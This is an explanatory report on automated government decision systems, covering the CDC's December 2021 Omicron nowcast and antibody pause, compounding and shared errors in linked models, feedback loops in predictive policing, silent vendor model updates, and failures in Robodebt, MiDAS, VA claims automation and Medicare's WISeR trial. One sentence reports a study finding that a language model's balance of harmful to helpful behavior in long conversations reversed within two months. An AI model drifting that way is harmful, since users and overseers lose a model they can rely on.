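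There is still good circumstantial evidence that the nowcast influenced the pause. An agency cannot decide when to stop sending out a drug from laboratory results alone, because the decision also depends on how many patients have the resistant variant. CDC had planned for this use. Paul and colleagues named antibody distribution as a decision that its variant estimates could inform. There was also a precedent in June 2021, when HHS stopped shipping the Lilly combination nationwide after CDC found that two other resistant variants, Beta and Gamma, were increasing. In December, HHS acted three days after the high estimate, said it was waiting for CDC's next data and relaxed the rule the day after those data came out. The nowcast very probably affected the timing of the pause, though HHS might have paused the drugs a week or two later anyway.

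Politics and medical practice played a part in the reversal. KFF Health News reports that shipments resumed after complaints from Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and some doctors, who argued that the drugs could still help where Delta persisted. HHS cited "significant variability" in Omicron's prevalence and new treatment guidelines, according to CBS News' *Omicron now 95% of new COVID-19 infections in U.S., CDC estimates*. These explanations are compatible, since the revised estimate gave the critics a much stronger case. But DeSantis later doubted that the drugs failed against Omicron at all, because some patients had recovered after taking them. This was weak evidence, since many patients recover without treatment.

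HHS had stopped supplying the two older treatments while they could still help many patients, and it resumed when they could help very few. For the week of January 3, it allocated about 99,000 courses of them and 48,000 of sotrovimab. On January 4, CDC estimated that Omicron had reached 95.4 percent in the week ending January 1. Only one of the ten regions, which covers Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska, was still below 80 percent.

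Hospitals used about 72,000 more doses from January 5 to 18. The government had already bought those doses for about $2,100 each, or roughly $150 million in total. Some doctors believed Delta was still circulating locally, and others said they were desperate to try something.

On January 24, FDA restricted both treatments to patients likely to have a variant the drugs could treat, which ruled out their use everywhere in the US. Cavazzoni (2022) explains in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* that this would spare patients side effects from drugs with no expected benefit. The evidence was much stronger by then. CDC estimated Omicron's national share at above 99 percent, and HHS (2022) had compared this with estimates from the pharmacy chain Walgreens and reports from state health officials and found that they all agreed.

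### An estimate about six days early

O'Connor defended the first estimate, telling the *New York Times* that the 73 percent was less wrong than "the timing to get there", according to HealthDay. By the equation, Omicron's share would take a little over six days to go from 40.6 to 73.2 percent, which is almost exactly two doublings of the ratio between Omicron and Delta. CDC's figure of 77 percent for the following week supports him, and Omicron passed 95 percent by the week ending January 8.

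The strength of this defense depends on the decision. Drugs reach patients days or weeks after HHS allocates them, so an official planning January's supplies needed to know January's variants. For that purpose, 73 percent was a better guide than the true 41 percent. But Maryland applied a decision about future supplies to patients who were already waiting. A clinic deciding whether to treat someone on December 23 needed to know which variants people had that day, and it could not make up for a refusal by treating the patient in January.

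Critics mixed up the dates as well. Fox News reported that Delta caused 77 percent of cases when the pause began, but that was CDC's revised figure for the week ending December 18. In CDC's January revision, Omicron made up 77 percent of cases in the week of the pause and Delta about 23 percent.

Even a small share could mean many patients, because total cases were rising fast. The US reported an average of about 316,000 cases a day in the week to December 29, according to CDC's *Interpretive Summary for January 7, 2022* (2022). Delta's share fell from about 23 to 5 percent between Christmas week and the week after, which implies between 15,000 and 73,000 new Delta cases a day. Most of these people would not have qualified for antibodies, but those who did had a treatment that worked.

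### Deciding from the whole interval

Suppose a clinic has 100 eligible patients and no way of telling which variant each one has. It can offer only the older antibodies. Giving them to a patient with Omicron does 1 unit of harm, through side effects, false reassurance and an occupied infusion chair. Refusing them to a patient with Delta does k units of harm. If p is Omicron's share, the expected losses are:

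loss from treating everyone = 100 × p

loss from stopping = 100 × (1 − p) × k

Stopping is better when p, the Omicron share of cases, is above k ÷ (1 + k), where k is how many times worse it is to refuse a Delta patient than to treat an Omicron patient for nothing. If refusing a Delta patient is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent, so the estimate of 73 percent would not have justified a nationwide stop even if it had been exact.

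Under an earlier FDA rule, patients were not supposed to receive the Lilly combination if they came from areas where the prevalence of resistant variants was above 5 percent. In this model, that limit implies that a useless treatment is 19 times as bad as a refusal. That could be reasonable when a good alternative is available, because refusing one drug then does the patient little harm. REGEN-COV was likely to work against Beta and Gamma, but in December the only antibody treatment that still worked against Omicron was scarce. If an agency keeps the same threshold after the alternatives change, it is weighing the two errors incorrectly.

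Suppose k is 2.5, which puts the threshold at 71 percent. Suppose also, as a rough approximation of CDC's interval, that the true share has a two-thirds chance of being 73 percent, a one-sixth chance of being 34 percent, and a one-sixth chance of being 95 percent.

| Omicron's true share | Probability | Loss from treating everyone | Loss from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1/6 | 34 | 165 |
| 73% | 2/3 | 73 | 67.5 |
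| 95% | 1/6 | 95 | 12.5 |
| Weighted average | | 70.2 | 74.6 |

An official who looks only at the central figure would stop, because 67.5 is less than 73. Over the whole interval, treating everyone has the lower expected loss, because the interval reaches 39 points below the central figure but only 22 above it, and because stopping by mistake at 34 percent causes a large loss. This result depends on the assumed losses, and the two answers differ only if k is between about 2.4 and 2.7. With a k of 4, treating everyone is better whether the official uses the central figure or the whole interval.

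The losses in this example rise in proportion to the number of patients, so only the average share affects the choice between treating and stopping. The width of the interval matters more for deciding whether to get better information first. If the clinic knew which of the three shares was correct, it could choose the better action in each case, and its average loss would fall from 70.2 to 52.8. An official who takes 73 percent as certain would see no reason to pay or wait for that information.

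Testing each patient would work even better, since the clinic could then treat everyone with Delta and nobody with Omicron. A clinic in San Diego did this by sending positive samples to a laboratory that screened them for S-gene target failure. It gave REGEN-COV to the patients with Delta and saved its sotrovimab for those with Omicron. S-gene target failure had probably helped to distort the national estimate, but it was a good guide to which variant a patient had. KFF Health News found that few other clinics in the country were using it.

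## What changes when several data systems and models are linked?

The decision to withhold antibody drugs in December 2021 followed a short series of steps, with officials involved between most of them. When systems are linked, however, software can pass a record, a match or a score from one to the next without anyone looking at it. This creates problems that can't be found by testing each system separately.

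### Errors that add up

Suppose a benefits office uses one system to read payslips, a second to match claimants to tax records, and a third to check whether their income is below the limit. Each is right 97 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 91.3 percent of cases (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). About 870 of every 10,000 claims then contain at least one mistake, while a manager who looks at only one system would expect 300.

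The systems' errors are often not independent. For example, a claimant with an unusual name and two part-time jobs may be difficult for every system. The table shows how much this overlap in errors matters when each system is wrong 3 percent of the time.

| Where the three systems go wrong | All three right | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always on different claims | 91.0% | 0% |
| Independently | 91.3% | 0.003% |
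| Always on the same claims | 97.0% | 3% |

Shared errors make a pipeline more accurate overall because the mistakes affect fewer people, but they make a cross-check much less reliable. If the office used three systems to confirm the same fact and acted when all three agreed, independent errors would produce at most 27 wrong confirmations per million cases, while fully shared errors could produce 30,000.

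Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap may arise because certain wrong answers are close to the right one. An office that treats agreement between two such models as confirmation would accept a wrong answer in most cases where both are wrong.

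The 91 percent figure applies to the steps, and the decisions may be right more often. If the limit is $2,100 a month, misreading $1,812 as $1,821 doesn't change the decision. But a pipeline can also introduce errors by dropping information about uncertainty. If the matching system is 60 percent sure that it has found the right tax record but passes on only the word "match", the income check treats the match as certain. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, lists such bare values among the signs of a poorly designed system. It recommends that a prediction carry information about the model that produced it and how the prediction should be used.

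### Small error rates and large populations

Suppose a pension agency compares the records of 50 million living people with the month's death records. If the system wrongly matches 0.5 percent of these people to a death record, it flags 250,000 living people as dead. If another 150,000 members did die that month and the system finds them all, it produces 400,000 flags in total. Five out of eight flags are wrong, even though the system handled 99.5 percent of the records correctly.

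If the errors are random, a different 250,000 people are flagged each month, and about 2.9 million people get at least one false flag within a year. If the errors have a lasting cause, such as a common name and a shared birthday, the same 250,000 people have to prove every month that they are alive.

An error rate can also be per comparison rather than per person. Comparing 50 million members with 150,000 death records makes 7.5 trillion pairs, so a supplier's rate of one false match per million comparisons would produce 7.5 million false matches. Agencies can reduce this number by comparing only records that share a detail such as year of birth, but they need to know whether the supplier's rate is per comparison or per person.

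Checking 400,000 flags by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time clerks. An agency without that many staff has a strong incentive to stop payments automatically and wait for complaints. Doing so delegates the decision to the system, even if nobody has formally approved that.

### Changes upstream

Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. A housing office might read income estimates from a file that the tax department writes for its own use. The tax department has no reason to warn the housing office before changing the file, because it doesn't know the housing office uses the file.

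Improving the data in one system can cause errors in another. Suppose the tax department's estimates are 10 percent too low, so that someone who earns $2,000 a month appears to earn $1,800. The housing office's model, fitted to past cases, treats $1,800 as $2,000. Then the tax department fixes its error, which causes concept drift in the housing model. The file now contains the correct $2,000, but the model treats it as about $2,220. If the income limit for a subsidy is $2,100, the tenant loses the subsidy because another department's data became more accurate.

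Sculley and colleagues describe this kind of silent correction and warn that if engineers stack one correction on another, improving any one part can eventually make the whole pipeline less accurate. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists such "correction cascades" as a problem in current AI systems.

One remedy is to freeze a copy of the upstream data and switch to a new version only after testing it. The housing office would then keep using the old estimates until it had refitted its model. However, frozen data become outdated, and the office has to maintain two versions during the change. This remedy also works only if the office knows which systems it depends on.

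### When one model's output is another's input

A model can also receive worse input when conditions are harder for the model before it. *RectiCast* (Ju, Shi and Ni, 2025) studies this in rainfall nowcasting, where forecasters often use two models in sequence. The first uses five radar images to predict the broad movement of rain over the next 100 minutes, and the second adds local detail.

Developers train the first model to minimize squared error, which rewards it for predicting an average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the model predicts moderate rain over both. The number of possible outcomes grows with time, so its images become blurrier the further ahead it forecasts. The detail model therefore has to work from a sharp image for the next few minutes and a smeared one for an hour later. (The shift depends on how far ahead the forecast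 looks. The first model does not get worse from month to month.)

Ju and colleagues scored each system by the overlap between predicted and actual rain, where 1 is perfect. The first model alone scored 0.287, and adding a detail model raised this to 0.316. Adding a step between the two to correct the blur raised the score only modestly, to 0.327, and training that step required later radar images.

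They also compared several existing two-stage systems. The one that was most accurate for the first few minutes lost accuracy fastest as the first model's images blurred, because its second stage relied on each image separately. A buyer who tested the second stage only on sharp images would have chosen the system most sensitive to blur.

The same thing could happen in a benefits office that uses a language model to summarize claimants' letters and another model to score the summaries. Suppose the office tests both models on one-page letters, and then claimants begin sending 20-page medical files. If the summaries become vaguer, the scores may change even though the scoring model and the claimants have not.

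### Decisions that shape the next data

Many systems that decide about people help determine what data an agency collects next, because the agency learns about fraud mainly where it investigates and about crime partly where it patrols. A flu nowcast, by contrast, does not determine which clinics report to CDC.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the consequences with an urn of colored balls. A city has one patrol and two areas, A and B. The balls are the system's data, with red balls standing for crimes recorded in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the police draw a ball, go to the area it stands for, and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of that color.

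Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the police don't learn to divide their time equally, as they should. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, the long-run share of black balls is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 percent. Chance early on determines where the patrols go, and the patrols then produce records that seem to justify sending them there.

Now suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B. If x is the current share of black balls, the chance that the next ball added is black is

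0.11x ÷ (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

This is greater than x whenever the urn holds both colors: 52.4 percent when x is 50 percent, for example, and 90.8 percent when x is 90 percent. The share of black balls therefore tends to rise, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 percent. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4 percent of them to B, but the system ends up sending all of them there.

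They then ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. One area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the simulation sent it 100 percent. Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because those records don't depend on where the police are. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, their formula gives that area about 60 percent, which is much closer but still too high. When they simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, its allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level.

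The remedy is to give less weight to records from places the police visit often. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the system discards 90 percent of the crimes that patrols discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in B. In the simulations, this brought patrol allocations close to the true crime rates. But Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols are equally good at finding crime in both areas, and they acknowledge that the remedy might fail if they are not. The remedy also requires some patrols in every area, because weighting cannot recover crimes from a place nobody visits.

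Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of such feedback. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on that model's predictions. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, but here they depend on θ. A model with settings θ* is *performatively stable* if

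θ* minimizes the average error on data from D(θ*)

A model is stable if developers who refit it to the data its own use produced would get the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting reaches a stable model under certain conditions, roughly that the predictions do not affect the data too strongly. A stable model can still lead to a bad policy. If an urn holds only black balls, for example, every patrol goes to B and every new record comes from B, so refitting changes nothing.

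Predictions can also prompt actions that make them wrong, as the review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out. Suppose a city predicts which families face eviction and helps them with rent, so few of them lose their homes. If the city then refits its model without recording who received help, the model will rate such families as low-risk, and the city will stop helping them. Anyone who checked the original predictions against the outcomes would also wrongly conclude that the model had overestimated the risk.

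*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) states that predictions are performative whenever they concern people. That seems too strong, since a prediction that nobody hears about or acts on cannot change anything.

### Many offices, one model

When several agencies buy the same model, their mistakes coincide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarizes Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theory that when institutions share a model, their errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. In practice, the correlation will be less than perfect if the agencies hold different records or give the model different instructions.

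If ten offices each have a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is 0.5 a year, whether or not they share a model. If they use separate systems that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they share one system, that chance is 5 percent, and when it fails, no working office is left to take over or to notice that another office's refusals look strange. However, a single repair fixes all ten.

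Kim and colleagues tested the effect on individuals with real résumés and 20 language models. In their simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a different language model, about 20 percent got none. If every employer used the same model with the same job description, 75 percent would get none, because all the employers would pick the same quarter. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every exclusion is an error.

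Kim and colleagues also found an advantage of sharing a model. When each employer had one job to fill, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. This applies to housing or school places, where a place that one person declines goes to another, but not to disability benefits, where a person whom one office wrongly refuses gains nothing when someone else is approved.

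### Models that the agency does not control

An agency that uses a commercial language model usually sends text to the vendor's computers and gets an answer back. The vendor can change the model, the hidden instructions that accompany each request, or the output filters without any change to the agency's own software.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this happens. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, but a sudden, lasting shift suggests that something has changed. The team found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year. At that rate, a pipeline with three such models would undergo two or three changes a year.

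The risk varied greatly between providers. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models that various companies host and whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's 19 services had none, but two occurred on the four services that Microsoft's Azure ran, and at least one of those involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. The method cannot show whether a change would have altered any real decision. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers to explain, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

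Many vendors offer a dated version of a model that is supposed to stay the same. Using the dated version is safer than using a general name, which the vendor can point to a new model at any time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that one DeepSeek model name had covered ten releases in 19 months. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 under a general name, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed within two months.

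Even when a model version is dated, users must still trust the developer to run the version it names. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model developers and found none that let outsiders confirm that the model answering requests was the one in its published safety tests. This does not show that any developer secretly swapped models. They also found that one hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so the technology for such a check exists.

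*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) is the one report of a dated version changing. It describes running the same experiment on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect that was strong in May was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experimental setup could also produce eight exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same version, as served by OpenAI, from June to December 2025 and found no change.

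Faults in a vendor's equipment can have similar effects. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an episode in which routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests.

An agency can also lose access to a model that its other tools depend on. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on March 2 three departments told their staff to stop, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that this moved the cutoff of the chatbot's training data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until March 6 to move them. A federal judge ruled the ban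 unlawful almost six months later (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)).

In June, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all customers after a government export control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). An agency could have lost a model that week even if neither its vendor nor its managers wanted the change.

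Replacing a model with an equally accurate one can still change who is refused. Two models that are each right 95 percent of the time can disagree on as many as 10 percent of yes-or-no cases if they make their mistakes on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. The agency's average error rate would look the same after the switch, even though thousands of claimants would get a different answer.

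Contractors may have no more control over the models than the agency does. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, objected to a proposed federal contract rule that would make it answer for models it does not control (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The objection is self-interested, but the company that signs the contract may indeed be unable to tell the agency when a model has changed.

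### Would much more capable models solve this?

Much of the research above used simple statistical models or now-outdated language models. AI systems now prove major mathematical theorems and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, so it is reasonable to ask whether these problems will persist.

Capable models should remove some of these problems. A good language model can detect that a payslip shows a year's pay in a box meant for a month's, or use a claimant's letter to tell apart two people with the same name in the tax records. It might also detect that patrol records reflect where the police went, and reweight them unprompted. If each of the three systems in the benefits office were right 99.9 percent of the time, the whole chain would be right 99.7 percent of the time.

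Even if better matching cut the pension agency's false-match rate from 0.5 to 0.01 percent, the agency would still flag 5,000 living people as dead every month because it checks so many people. Checking one model with another may also help less than expected. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Newer models make fewer errors, so shared errors may still become rarer, but an office cannot assume that two accurate models will err independently.

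Other problems come from information that the agency does not have. Because appeals reveal only some mistakes, an office that loses 100 appeals after 10,000 refusals may have made 100 wrong refusals or 3,000. No model, however capable, can work out the true number from the office's files. If someone loses a job on Monday and the employer reports it at the end of the month, the tax record is wrong until then. A capable model may take into account that such delays are common, but it has no data showing that this particular person has been laid off.

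A poorly defined target is an even harder problem. If an office trains a model to predict "fraud" from past investigations, the model learns to predict whom investigators accused, including any habit they had of treating honest mistakes as fraud. A more capable model would reproduce that habit more accurately. It could help reveal the problem, but legislators and officials would still have to decide whether a late form counts as fraud.

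AI agents could obtain some of the missing information. An agent could write to an employer, ask a claimant for a recent payslip, or select refused claims at random for a caseworker to decide again. This would improve on a model that only scores old records, and the random rechecks would give the agency its first sound estimate of how many refusals are wrong. But the agency would have to give the agent legal authority to contact people, pay caseworkers to do the rechecks, and accept finding that some of its past decisions were wrong.

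## What has gone wrong in government systems that decide from linked data?

Several governments have run linked pipelines much like the invented benefits office and pension agency. When such a system gets cases wrong, it matters whether it ever worked correctly. Google's flu estimates matched the CDC's figures for a while and then drifted. A system has an *invalid design* if its rule gives wrong answers even when every record is correct and up to date. In other cases the rule is sound but the records are old, or a person who could have caught the error never looked.

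### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the claimant earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had reported too little income. Software compared each person's annual income in tax office records with what the person had told Centrelink. If the two differed, Centrelink asked the person to explain, often with payslips from years earlier. If the person gave no explanation, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the period of employment, often the full 26 fortnights, and issued a debt.

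Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real rule had more steps). The benefit reaches zero when income reaches A$1,100 a fortnight. A fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other half she has no work, truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights of picking | 13 fortnights without work |
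|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | not claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates an overpayment of A$5,850 out of the A$6,500 she received, though she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right result for someone who claims all year and earns between A$100 and A$1,100 every fortnight, because each extra dollar then reduces the benefit by 50 cents regardless of when it is earned. It gives wrong results for people with irregular work, who are the most likely to need the benefit for part of a year.

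In this example, the tax office has the correct annual total and Centrelink has the correct fortnightly reports. The mistake is to treat the annual total as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, Centrelink staff investigated about 20,000 income mismatches a year. At its peak, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. Ministers and officials defended it by saying that income averaging was an old practice and that people had a chance to correct the figures. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

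The royal commission that reported in July 2023 called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging did not fit the legislation. The scheme's design was therefore invalid, and taking staff out of the process removed the people most likely to notice.

### MiDAS: silence treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013 and compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. According to lawsuits over the system, it spread those wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 a week for the whole quarter, and so to have worked while claiming benefits.

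MiDAS also decided whether the claimant had lied. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used, and could issue a fraud finding if they did not reply within ten days. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The usually quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an early batch of 22,427 fully automated findings. A reversal means that the agency found no fraud, but some of the people involved may still have been overpaid because of honest mistakes.

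Staff involvement probably helped, but nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the difference between 85 and 44 percent may partly be because staff handled easier cases. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the accusations were wrong, possibly because staff were looking at the same misleading wage figures.

Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. The design was invalid because you cannot tell what someone earned in a given week from a quarterly total, or that someone meant to deceive from an unanswered questionnaire.

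### Veterans' claims: mostly fixed rules, with people in some places

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The VA uses several automated tools to process claims. Hogan reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (November 2026) that VA employees blamed one of these tools for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

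That tool is probably Automated Decision Support, which The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, counts among VA's AI programs. A 2024 presentation on the US Special Operations Command's website describes a more ordinary process. Fixed rules first select the claims that the tool can handle, excluding, for example, those from veterans with a dishonorable discharge and those that contain the word "tort". The tool then pulls medical and service records from VA hospitals and earlier submissions, extracts data and indexes the results. The extraction may well use machine learning, but a claims processor makes the decision. FedScoop reported that a VA official told Congress that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation".

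The danger is that the tool misses a record and the employee doesn't notice. Sandra Flint, a senior VA benefits official, replied to lawmakers in April that employees can go and find data that seem to be missing (Government Executive, 2026). That works only if something in the file suggests a gap. If the tool misses a veteran's hearing test, the index looks the same as if the veteran had never had one.

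Errors can rise without the tool becoming less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff get 5 percent of claims wrong without the tool and 10 percent with it. If VA raises the tool's share of claims from 20 to 60 percent, the overall error rate rises from 6 to 8 percent, although neither method has changed. Some errors may also come from inexperienced or tired staff, because VA hired many people and used a lot of overtime to cut its backlog by more than 70 percent, according to The War Horse.

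VA's inspector general, an independent watchdog within the department, has better evidence on some of the other tools. VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined a tool that gathered blood-pressure data into a summary sheet for staff. OrangeSlices AI's *VA OIG* quotes the report's finding that 16 of 60 claims, or 27 percent, contained errors about the veteran's usual blood pressure or whether the claim needed a medical exam. If the sample was random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 39 percent. A person made the final decision on these claims, so human review did not prevent the errors.

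The VA's calculator for disability payments gave wrong results for reasons unrelated to AI. In November 2023, someone alleged that it was inaccurate for certain combinations of disabilities, and inspectors confirmed this and found more such combinations (VA Office of Inspector General, 2025). The inspectors tested scenarios, not individual veterans' claims, so the number of people affected is unknown (Dayton Daily News, *VA’s disability calculator produced wrong results, costing some vets thousands of dollars*).

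The most detailed findings concern monthly payments to survivors of veterans who died from a service-related condition. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), VA's automated system extracts data from scanned documents such as death certificates and applies predefined rules. If a claim satisfies every rule, the system can grant it, authorize the payment and write the letter without human involvement. It sends all other claims to staff. VA has given an assurance that people decide every claim. That assurance covers disability claims, so it doesn't strictly contradict the review, but it could easily mislead.

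The software can only grant benefits, so no survivor is refused by software alone. This is a sensible safeguard, and the evidence supported most of the roughly 8,100 automatic grants between September 2023 and August 2024. But inspectors estimated from two samples of 80 that at least 2 percent of the grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. In some cases the system had granted the benefit without medical evidence linking the death to military service.

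However, at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters broke a legal or procedural requirement. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 notices left out findings in the survivor's favor, which VA would normally have to accept in any later dispute.

A VA analyst had reported the incomplete lists of evidence in April 2020, a month before VA began phasing in the system. VA closed the report that same month without making a change. When inspectors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

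VA did check its automated decisions in the meantime, but its checklist mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and been right to grant the claim. The checklist for ordinary claims also covered the legal requirements for evidence and letters. If a system's rules are defective, it can pass the automated-claims check every year while sending out defective letters.

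VA accepted the inspectors' recommendations in whole or in part, questioned how they had chosen their sample, and said it was moving to a new platform. Nearly all the automated decisions had failed to meet a requirement for long explanations, which VA dropped after seeing the early findings in March 2025. The inspectors agreed that short explanations are often enough, but pointed out that the software cannot identify the cases that need longer ones.

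The burial benefits system had a similar gap. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes a surviving spouse who ticked "no" for transport costs but sent in a receipt for $735 in transport costs. The system paid the other benefits correctly but ignored the receipt because nobody had written a rule for transport. A good language model would probably have detected the contradiction, so more capable AI could improve on fixed rules here. Both the burial and survivors' systems had defective rules from the start. There is too little evidence to say what is wrong with Automated Decision Support.

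### WISeR: a trial that began before the software was ready

Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for people over 65, has rarely required *prior authorization*, meaning that doctors must get approval before a procedure. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year trial of prior authorization for 13 services in six states. The services include spinal steroid injections and electrical nerve stimulators.

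A doctor sends the request and the patient's records to a private company, either directly or through one of Medicare's regional claims contractors. The company uses AI to check them against Medicare's coverage rules, then approves or refuses the request. Doctors may skip this step, but the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* notes that their claims then get a detailed review after treatment.

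Accounts differ on how much the AI does and who makes the decision. The Ohio State Medical Association (2026) published slides by Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, that describe AI that finds specific information in patients' charts. Think Global Health quotes an unnamed engineer at one of the companies, who said that the AI works much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades and that CMS employees make the final decisions. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the companies conduct the reviews and that a human clinician must review every refusal. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, GAO concluded in May that the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

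Most of the documented problems come from the launch. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records and began publishing them in September with *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. CMS refused to delay, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was complete.

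In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced a second set of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The records include CMS's letters to four of the six companies. Hanson describes the letters. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. In Arizona, the company had sent no decision letters by late February. Innovaccer missed the January 5 deadline for its online portal and then an extended deadline a month later.

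Patients in Ohio faced delays despite automatic approval. In March, doctors there reported that some requests had waited more than six weeks and that they had to cancel operations for patients in pain. Hospitals in Washington State told their association that procedures they once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals have a financial interest in the outcome because they lose income when Medicare refuses a procedure, but CMS confirmed in its own letters that the companies were late.

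The records give much less evidence about whether the refusals were correct. Two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix, the company for Washington, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate proves little on its own, because CMS chose services with a history of waste and fraud. EFF writes that CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan, but *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Virtix denied receiving such a demand. CMS did write to Virtix on March 17 about "denial patterns that raise questions".

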